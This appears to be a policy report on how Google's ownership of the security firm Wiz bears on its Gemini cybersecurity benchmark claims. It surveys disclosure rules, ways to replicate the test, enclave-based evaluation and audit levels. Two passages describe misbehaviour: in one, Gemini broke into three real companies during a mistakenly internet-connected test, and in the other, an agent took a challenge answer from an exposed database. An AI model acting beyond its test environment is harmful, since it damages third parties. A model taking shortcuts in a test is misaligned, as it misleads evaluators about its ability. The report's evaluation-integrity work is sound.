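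A newer FTC rule, 16 CFR Part 465, is binding and carries civil penalties. Since October 2024, it has prohibited a business from misrepresenting that an organization it owns provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. This very nearly describes a subsidiary that evaluates its parent's model. Google described the September benchmark as Wiz's internal benchmark and did not call it independent, so it probably complied. Claiming that "independent tests by Wiz" put Gemini first would be much riskier, although a court might have to decide whether a benchmark score is a review or opinion.

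### Advertising rules in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from hiding the commercial intent of a message, for example by paying for a magazine article that promotes their product without disclosing the payment. The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the UK's competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

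These rules probably don't cover the September claim, because Google published it in its own product announcement, where the commercial intent is obvious. The rules also protect consumers, and the buyers of a cybersecurity model are mostly organizations. The rules would matter more if Wiz's staff recommended Gemini to the public in a trade magazine without mentioning who owns their company.

For advertising aimed at businesses, the EU has a separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising, and the UK has equivalent regulations. An advertiser that compares its product with a competitor's must compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. This applies even if the advertisement identifies the competitor only by implication. The phrase "other leading frontier models" arguably identifies competitors this way, because very few companies make such models.

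Buyers cannot verify the September recall figure because Google did not name the rivals or publish the tasks. This rule comes closer than any other advertising rule to requiring a company to disclose its method. A regulator or competitor would still have to bring a case, and other developers may hesitate to bring one because their own launch claims omit similar details.

### Conflict statements in research

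NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to declare who funded their work and any related financial interests outside it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks for more, including a form that covers each author's relevant relationships over the previous 36 months. Under its recommendations, authors should also describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analyzing the data and deciding to publish.

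If Wiz's engineers submitted the Arena to NeurIPS, they would have to declare Google's interest. The medical editors' question about the sponsor's role would be even more useful, because the answer could show whether Google was able to block a bad result. Asking the same question about FrontierMath could have revealed OpenAI's funding sooner.

Both sets of rules apply only to authors who submit papers to the conference or to journals that follow the committee's recommendations. They do not cover Google's launch announcements or Wiz's blog posts.

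### The EU code of practice

Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

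Google could not reasonably use Wiz to meet this requirement, but could still use it for internal testing. The second exemption may be a weakness, because a developer that buys a security firm leaves fewer qualified outsiders.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed in August 2026. Google and OpenAI have both signed the code, according to the Commission's list of signatories as quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

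*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems. It could therefore cover a powerful Gemini model but would not cover Wiz's Atlas system.

Appendix 3 of the code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. This means the score should not be an accident of the setup, it should carry over to real use, and others should be able to reproduce it. Buyers would want the same from the September benchmark, but the chapter is about assessing systemic risks, so a developer does not have to meet these standards for every score it advertises.

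The code is vaguer about what access outside evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. Outside tests may therefore be less thorough than the internal ones they are supposed to check.

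### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

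The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the framework requirement "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate."

SB 53 doesn't define a third-party evaluator or set criteria for its independence. It defines an "affiliate" as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, but uses the term only to calculate a developer's revenue. Wiz is Google's affiliate under this definition, so its sales count toward the $500 million threshold. The law doesn't specify whether Google may list Wiz as a third party. The legislature could fix this by adding a sentence that excludes affiliates.

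Google would still take a risk by listing Wiz as a third party. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Google could point out that it doesn't define "third party".

The larger limitation is that SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack can qualify if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Google might therefore have to summarize a penetration test it used to assess this risk. It would not have to explain a claim that its model finds more flaws than rival models at lower cost, because that claim is about product quality. A small model like Flash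 Cyber may also fall below the law's computing threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including their use of third parties. Like California's law, the act doesn't define a third-party evaluator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the bill originally required large developers to retain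 third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing it.

The RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose who owns them, but not which evaluators they own. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they must file an ownership statement and renew it at least every two years. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a publicly traded company must list anyone who owns 50% or more.

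Without passing another law, New York could ask developers to state in their transparency reports any ownership tie to each evaluator. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce it, and that office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

### Illinois and California's auditor laws

Illinois has the clearest rule against a developer using its own subsidiary as an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins explains that a developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor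 a fee, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

Google therefore could not use Wiz as its auditor, and Meta could not use Scale AI while it holds a stake in the company. The rule would not exclude a firm like Irregular merely because a developer provides much of its income.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. False statements about catastrophic risk or compliance become illegal that day, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits begin a year later, and developers will have to publish a redacted version of each report. An auditor could examine how Google uses Wiz's tests in its safety decisions, but would have no duty to check a recall figure in a product announcement.

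California has also passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, but neither law requires developers to have an audit. From January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the state may conduct a "covered AI audit".

AB 1405 defines auditor independence broadly, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Newsom signed an executive order nine days later that brought some of the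 two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

This definition should exclude Wiz from auditing Google. However, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Testing how well Gemini finds flaws in websites is a different activity, so Wiz can continue doing it without registering.

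OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

### Guidance on reporting a test

The most useful guidance on disclosure comes from Canada's AI Safety Institute, and it covers both the tie and the method. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, addresses model developers as well as outside evaluators. At a minimum, it asks them to report:

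- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the model's version and settings
- statistical uncertainty and other limits on the results
- potential conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

The last item would cover Google's ownership of Wiz, although the note does not specifically mention ownership. The note also explains how evaluators can disclose information about security benchmarks without revealing dangerous tasks. They can describe how they created and checked the tasks, and can provide general information or made-up examples.

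The international network of government AI institutes is more specific about settings in its best-practice document, completed in July 2026. It says evaluators should record each model's reasoning effort, its provider and whether its safeguards were on, and should justify that last choice. They should also keep full logs, run several trials per task, report uncertainty, and document the settings they tried and rejected. From the record of rejected settings, a reader could see whether Wiz had spent far more effort on Gemini than on rival models.

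The document also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that the evaluator writes down and approves the experiments before testing the model. If Google had committed in advance to reporting certain security benchmarks for Gemini 4, readers would not have to wonder why ExploitGym disappeared from the table between Carbon and Neon.

The network wrote this guidance for third-party evaluators but did not address who owns the evaluator. It also left agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, out of scope, and penetration tests are usually agentic. The network says that many of the practices apply to agentic tests anyway, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

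The International Network takes three principles from NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests should allow fair comparisons between models, reflect real conditions of use and keep costs under control. The first two principles would require Wiz to explain its harness and settings, because readers cannot judge fairness or realism without knowing these. NIST is also preparing a broader testing standard, but *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes it as a high-level framework without specific prescriptions, so it is unlikely to settle what companies must disclose.

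The Frontier Model Forum asks for less separation between evaluator and developer. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists "independence of judgment" among the features of an effective assessment, along with a clear method and suitable expertise. It also allows "sufficiently independent" internal assessors to do some of the work. Wiz could meet that standard if Google let Wiz's engineers reach their own conclusions.

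Readers can check an evaluator's ownership in a few minutes, whereas they cannot observe its independence of judgment from outside. The Forum's report does not mention ownership, and it would be more useful if it recommended disclosing both. It also describes the practices of the Forum's members without setting a standard, and it excludes general tests of model performance, so the September claim is probably outside its scope.

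The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are examining. They suggest that following such standards could save developers and evaluators time negotiating terms. This would mainly help outside evaluators, since a subsidiary's access depends on its owner.

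### How the rules apply to the September claim

| Rule or guidance | Covers | Binds | Status in December 2026 | Applies to the September claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC endorsement guides | Tie | Advertisers and endorsers, through the FTC Act | In effect | Possibly, if enough readers think Wiz is independent |
| FTC rule on company-owned reviewers | Tie | Businesses | In force | Probably not, because Google did not claim independence |
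| EU and UK rules on hidden advertising | Tie | Businesses selling to consumers | In force | Probably not |
| EU and UK rules on comparative advertising | Method | Advertisers | In force | Possibly |
| NeurIPS and medical journal rules | Tie, and the sponsor's role for journals | Authors of papers | In effect | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Both | Signatories | In effect, voluntary | No, unless Google uses the test to assess systemic risk |
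| California SB 53 | Use of third parties | Large developers | In force | No, unless Google uses the test to assess catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Use of third parties | Large developers | From January 2027 | No |
| Illinois Act | Auditor's financial ties | Large developers and their auditors | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditor's ties and reports | Auditors | Signed, registration required from 2029 | No |
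| Canadian guidance | Both | Nobody | Published | Yes, as advice |
| International best practice and NIST AI 800-2 | Method | Nobody | Published; NIST's version cited as a draft in July | Partly, as advice |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Method and independence of judgment | Nobody | Published | Probably not |
| AEF-1 | Conditions for outside evaluations | Evaluators and developers that adopt it | Published, voluntary | No, because Wiz is not an outside evaluator |

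### A model disclosure statement

Google could disclose its relationship with Wiz and the test method in fewer than 150 words. The blanks below are for facts that Google and Wiz have not made public.

> Google develops Gemini and owns Wiz. These results come from Wiz's private penetration testing benchmark, which contains ____ known flaws. ____ ran the test, and ____ decided whether to publish the results. The people who train Gemini ____ (had / had not) seen the tasks or earlier scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had 7.5–9.7 ____ (percentage points / percent) higher recall than ____, with a 95% margin of error of ____. It found ____% of the flaws and raised ____ false alarms, compared with ____% and ____ for the rivals. Its cost per ____ was 2.3–5.2 times lower, at ____ prices. Each model had ____ attempts per task, with the ____ harness and ____ reasoning effort. Guardrails were ____ for Gemini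 and ____ for the rivals. The status of outside replication is ____.

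## How can an outsider repeat the test?

Nobody outside Google appears to have repeated Wiz's web penetration test of Gemini 4 Carbon. An outsider could check such a result in five ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the owner must hand over | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the saved transcripts | Transcripts, answer key and scoring rules | Grading mistakes, cheating by the model, miscounted refusals | Whether the owner left out other attempts |
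| Rerun the same tasks in the same harness | Tasks, harness, settings and access to the same model version | Lucky scores and undisclosed settings | Bias in the tasks or harness |
| Rerun them in a common harness | Tasks and access to the same model version | How much of the lead comes from the owner's harness | Bias in the tasks |
| Test on held-out tasks of the same kind | Model access and an account of how it chose its tasks | Whether the model does well only on the original tasks | Whether the skill extends to other kinds of task |
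| Test the same skill on a separately built benchmark | Model access | Whether the lead survives a different test design | Why the two results differ, if they do |

The strongest checks require the least cooperation from the owner. Even if Google refused to share any of Wiz's tasks, an outsider with access to Carbon could still test it on other websites. But the weaker checks are better at explaining why results disagree, so a good replication would combine several checks.

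### The checks in practice

Regrading can catch successes that should not count. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes an agent that ran out of ways to attack a website, found a database that the testers had left open by mistake, and took the answer from it. A program that checked only the answer would have recorded a successful attack on the website.

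Outsiders can regrade only what the testers release. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Lee and Brumley published their code and the transcripts for the eight publicly available models. Outsiders apparently cannot regrade the most striking result, which came from the ninth model, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can rerun the benchmark because its code is public. *Independent ExploitBench Results*, an unofficial collection, includes transcripts of such reruns. Epoch AI also lists ExploitBench scores, but it takes them from the benchmark's own leaderboard, so they don't come from a separate test.

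*exploitbench eval* is a version of the benchmark for Inspect, an open-source testing framework. Its recommended settings give a model one attempt at each flaw, while Lee and Brumley counted the best of three attempts. A lower score in Inspect would therefore not show that the original score was wrong.

Even a shared harness can suit one model better than another. Lee and Brumley added prompts urging models to keep working or to submit what they had. GPT-5.5 then gained some control over V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. Connections to Gemini also failed about three times as often, which ended runs early.

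New tasks can produce a very different score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws were public, so Astra may have learned about them in training, but the new ones may also be harder. Human experts could help separate these explanations by rating the difficulty of both sets.

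Two separately built tests also compare Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate on one group of hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol, and that neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The tests give different impressions of Astra's limits, but both put it ahead of Sol, and a claim that one model leads depends on that ranking.

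### What gets in the way

Wiz has good reason to keep its tasks private, because published tasks may end up in the next model's training data. It could still let a trusted outsider run them under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the task files with each claim. This short code changes if anyone alters the files, so a later reviewer could use it to confirm that Wiz had handed over the original tasks.

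An outsider also needs access to the model. Google gave Carbon first to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program. An academic who only wants to check Google's claims may not qualify, and a security company that does qualify may not want to risk its early access by publishing an unfavorable result.

Outsiders also cannot switch off a model's guardrails, and those guardrails can hide what the model is able to do. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how many requests a user may send can leave evaluators with too few runs for reliable statistics. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning have a better chance of telling a refusal from a lack of ability.

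Some software contracts have a clause that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. Google's terms for Fairwind partners do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain such a clause. Anyone comparing three developers' models has to comply with three sets of terms.

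The public version of a model can also differ from the version that was tested. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a prerelease version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Someone who repeated the test on the public version might get a much lower score even if AISI had made no mistakes. Google could avoid this problem by keeping the exact version of Carbon that Wiz tested available for several months.

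The cost of running the test varies widely by model. ExploitBench gave each model three attempts at each of 41 flaws, or 123 runs. At the average costs Lee and Brumley reported, a full set cost about $25,000 for Mythos Preview, $3,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $95 for MiniMax M2.7. The extra prompts raised the cost for Mythos Preview to about $37,000.

Building a new task can cost far more than running a model on it. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in total, estimated from the median run, but AISI spent five months building the test network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

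### Why the test environment must be sealed

In a penetration test, a model tries to break into computer systems, so a mistake in the setup can harm people outside the test. In May 2026, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test Irregular was running. The exercise used a fictional company whose name matched a real one, and the environment had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real.

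Accidents like this are rare and hard to spot. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, an outsider who ran 2,000 simulations in an environment with the same fault would have an 18% chance of at least one accident. Ordinary monitoring tools help little, because they flag most of what a model does in a hacking test as suspicious.

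Irregular notified the developers in late July, about two months after the Gemini accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three similar cases, which the company found by reviewing its transcripts. Testers should therefore save full transcripts to find such accidents as well as to regrade the tests.

Sealing the environment makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet. One of the ten challenges in its test with Wiz required the agent to search public code repositories for leaked passwords. Someone repeating the test could put copies of those repositories inside the sealed network instead. The search would be easier than on the real internet, but protecting people outside the test is worth that loss of realism.

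The parties also need to agree in writing on the setup. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

Sabin also quoted Google's Heather Adkins calling Irregular "our training partner". The phrase may just be a loose description of the testing work, but if Irregular also helps train Gemini, readers of its test results should know.

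### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An outside evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers or ask for a copy of the model's weights (its trained parameters), a request most developers would refuse. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative in which Google and the evaluator put the model and the questions into a protected area of a computer, called an enclave, so that neither side can see the other's material.

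They give an outline of the process, and systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The evaluator encrypts its questions, and the developer encrypts the model's weights.
2. The computer starts the enclave and produces a signed statement that identifies the software inside it.
3. Each side compares the statement with the software it agreed to, and releases its decryption key only if they match.
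4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

The cryptographic evidence can show that the agreed software ran and that the setup kept each side's material private, but not that the questions were good, that Google had never seen similar ones elsewhere, or that customers get the same model. Google could address the last gap by publishing a hash of the tested weights and letting an auditor compare it with the version on sale. The cryptography also doesn't force anyone to publish a disappointing score.

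The enclave runs on Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service, so the evaluator is using Google's computers to keep secrets from Google. The encryption is meant to keep out even the company that operates the machines, but the evaluator still relies on Google for their physical security, and perhaps for the service that checks the signed statement. Researchers have broken into some enclaves after getting physical access to the hardware.

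An evaluator could ask independent experts to inspect the software and have a service outside Google check the statement. It could also ask to use another company's cloud, but Google would then have to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's computers. Google's cloud is probably good enough for most benchmarks, because Google would be taking a huge risk if it secretly broke into its own security product to improve a test score.

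Penetration tests would be harder to run in an enclave because they would need whole websites and hacking tools inside it, and runs can last hundreds of steps. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient for large computations.

If Wiz supplied the questions, Google would own both sides of the enclave.

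### What outside tests already offer

ExploitBench is a good example of an open design. Each model receives a known flaw in V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. A program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. The program uses random values that change between rounds, so a model cannot pass by copying a number from an old attack.

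On these results, a developer could truthfully advertise either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the leader, depending on which achievement it emphasizes. Without the extra prompts, Gemini gained some control over V8's memory on 16 flaws, more than any other public model. But it never got past V8's sandbox (the barrier that contains a successful attack), while GPT-5.5 did so on two flaws.

Lee and Brumley also tested GPT-5.5 in its developer's own harness, where it exploited one flaw to run its own code. They didn't do the same for Gemini, so this part of the study can't be used to compare the two models.

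The study has several commercial ties. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley free use of its models, and access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. They said Anthropic had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that OpenAI had also provided credits. Brumley works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, which builds training environments for frontier models, so the developers he ranks are potential customers. None of these ties gives Lee and Brumley an obvious reason to favor Google.

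AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a different skill, attacking a company's internal network. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The models started without login credentials and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

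Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Every run had the same target, so the results are strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about others. Even for that network, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

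AISI was unusually open about the test's weaknesses. It disclosed that the guardrails were off, that no human defenders were present and that it had disabled a Windows security feature for technical reasons. It also admitted that an error in its router setup gave the models more initial access than intended.

AISI is part of the British government, so no developer owns it, but it depends on developers for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreement with AISI as voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably end it after an unwelcome report.

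AISI can also compare rival developers' models. On an earlier simulated network, it averaged the results of 10 runs for each of two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, with up to 100 million tokens per run. If Google agreed, AISI could test Carbon against rival models in the same way.

### Who ran the outside benchmarks in Google's announcement

Constantin made clear that Google itself ran Carbon on the three outside security benchmarks in its launch announcement: SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and CWE-bench. Collinear, which runs CWE-bench, may have tested Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in September, but the Carbon scores are Google's own.

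Google probably did not run the main rival, GPT-6 Astra, on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. Google's table gave Astra 42.4%, the same score that noze quoted from OpenAI's launch. Carbon's lead of about 12 points therefore seems to be the gap between a score measured at Google and one measured at OpenAI.

The two companies may have used different settings. Lee and Brumley report that ExploitGym tests each model in its provider's own harness, with a time limit of two hours for most models and six for the best ones. A reader would need to know which limit each company used. Lee and Brumley also note that ExploitGym relies partly on an AI judge, but they built a competing benchmark and so have an interest in this comparison.

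### A protocol for the Carbon claim

An outsider could use the rules below to test the claim that Carbon leads in web penetration testing. The numbers are suggestions, and a team with more money could use more tasks.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 flaws on 40 new websites, plus 10 websites with no known flaws. People with no tie to any developer build them, and an experienced penetration tester finds and exploits every flaw first. |
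| Comparators | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Google listed at launch, plus the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. |
| Harnesses | Inspect for the main result, and each developer's own harness for a second result. |
| Attempts | Five per website in each harness, with a spending limit of $20 per attempt. The main score is the average for a single attempt. |
| Guardrails | On, as customers get them. The testers add runs with guardrails off only if all three developers allow it. |
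| Environment | No internet access. Someone who did not build the network checks it before the first run. |
| Analysis | Carbon leads if it finds more flaws than every rival and the 95% interval for each gap excludes zero. Refusals and timeouts count as failures. |
| Publication | The testers publish all results. Developers have 14 days to point out errors and write a reply, but no veto. |

The plan needs 2,000 runs (50 websites × four models × two harnesses × five attempts). Running the models would cost at most $40,000, or $20 per run. Building the websites would probably cost more. Whoever pays for the test should have no control over its rules or results.

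The tasks need to be hard enough to separate the models. When Wiz and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all three solved the same nine of the ten challenges, so the test could not rank them by number solved. Outside testers could try the new tasks on one older model from each developer and replace any task that all three older models solve every time.

A model should get credit for a flaw only if it retrieves a hidden string that can't be reached without exploiting that flaw. Wiz and Irregular found that without such a clear goal, agents report more false alarms and exaggerate minor findings. But real websites don't contain hidden strings, so the ten websites without known flaws show how often each model raises a false alarm. A human would still need to check any flaws reported on those ten, in case a model had found a real one that the builders missed.

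With 200 flaws, the test could reliably detect a lead of about 10 percentage points, but not one of 3. The testers should therefore commit to three possible conclusions: Carbon leads, a rival leads, or the result is inconclusive. They should publish the full plan and a hash of the tasks before the first run, so that nobody can change the rules after seeing the scores.

Each developer should agree to the publication terms before testing starts. The agreement should also cover what happens if a developer withdraws access partway through. The simplest rule is for the testers to publish the results they have and name the developer that withdrew.

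Wiz could make the replication much more informative by letting the same team run Wiz's private tasks too. If Carbon led on those tasks but not on the new ones, the choice of tasks would be the most likely reason. If Carbon led only in Google's own harness, the claim would hold for the model and harness together but not for the model alone. A lead on both sets of tasks in Inspect would support Google's claim far better than the statement Google published in October.

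## How can an independent audit be arranged?

An audit could show whether, for example, Wiz ran five tests and Google advertised only the one that Gemini 4 Carbon won. The auditor sees non-public information, including unpublished runs, how Wiz chose its tasks, Wiz's contacts with the people who train Gemini, and who approved the announcement. Repeating the test on a new set of websites can show whether Carbon still leads, but not whether Google left out other results.

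An audit could also help Google. If the records showed that Wiz had set its plan in advance and that Google had published every result, buyers would have a reason, which they now lack, to trust the October claim.

### The records an auditor would need

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Wiz's run logs and Google's server logs | Did Wiz run tests that nobody has published? |
| Every version of the task list, with reasons for changes | Did Wiz drop tasks that Gemini failed? |
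| Prompts and settings tried for each model, with dates | Did Gemini get more preparation than its rivals? |
| Messages between Wiz and Gemini's trainers | Did the trainers see tasks or scores before launch? |
| Contracts for access to rival models | Did a rival's terms limit what Wiz could test or publish? |
| Pay and bonus terms for the testers | Does anyone at Wiz earn more if Gemini does well? |
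| Drafts and approvals of the launch announcement | Who chose the wording, and who could have stopped it? |

The auditor should compare records that different people keep. If Google's servers logged 900 test runs from Wiz and Wiz's results folder held 600, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 300. They might be crashes or practice runs, or they might include a test in which Gemini did worse than another model. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should count a refusal of access without a good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

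Employees can explain in interviews what the records leave out, if they feel safe talking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an audit contract should state which employees may speak to the auditor and protect them when they do.

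### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan so far for such audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor checks | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
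|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system, by testing several versions and reading some internal documents | The company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practices, by repeating some internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
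| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware, tamper-evident logs and facilities, with several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

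Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

An audit of Wiz's tests would need to reach AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor could test Carbon and read what Google provided, but would mostly have to rely on Google's account of how Wiz produced its results. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to catch problems such as cherry-picking favorable results.

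AAL-2 still relies on samples. If Wiz has run 50 tests and five were flawed, an auditor who examines 10 at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one flawed test. If only one was flawed, the chance is 20%. The auditor should choose which tests to examine, because Google could otherwise offer the ones Wiz ran most carefully.

The proposal covers safety and security across a whole company, including misuse of models, unintended behavior and theft of data. A claim that Gemini finds more flaws than its rivals is mainly about product quality, so a full AAL-2 audit might barely examine it. But an auditor could apply the same methods to that one claim, probably for much less than $1 million.

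Several of the proposal's authors work at organizations that could gain from more auditing, such as Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it is mostly irrelevant to whether an auditor needs to see run logs.

### Keeping the auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the developer and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. They also propose that an audit firm avoid depending on one client. Other fields typically limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total, which would be hard to meet in AI. A $1 million audit would break the 15% limit for any firm with annual fees below about $6.7 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

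Developers and evaluators now negotiate their contracts in private, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. A developer can therefore approach several firms and hire the one that asks for the least access. Standard terms would give developers less reason to do this, because every firm would have to demand the same minimum access, independence and reporting.

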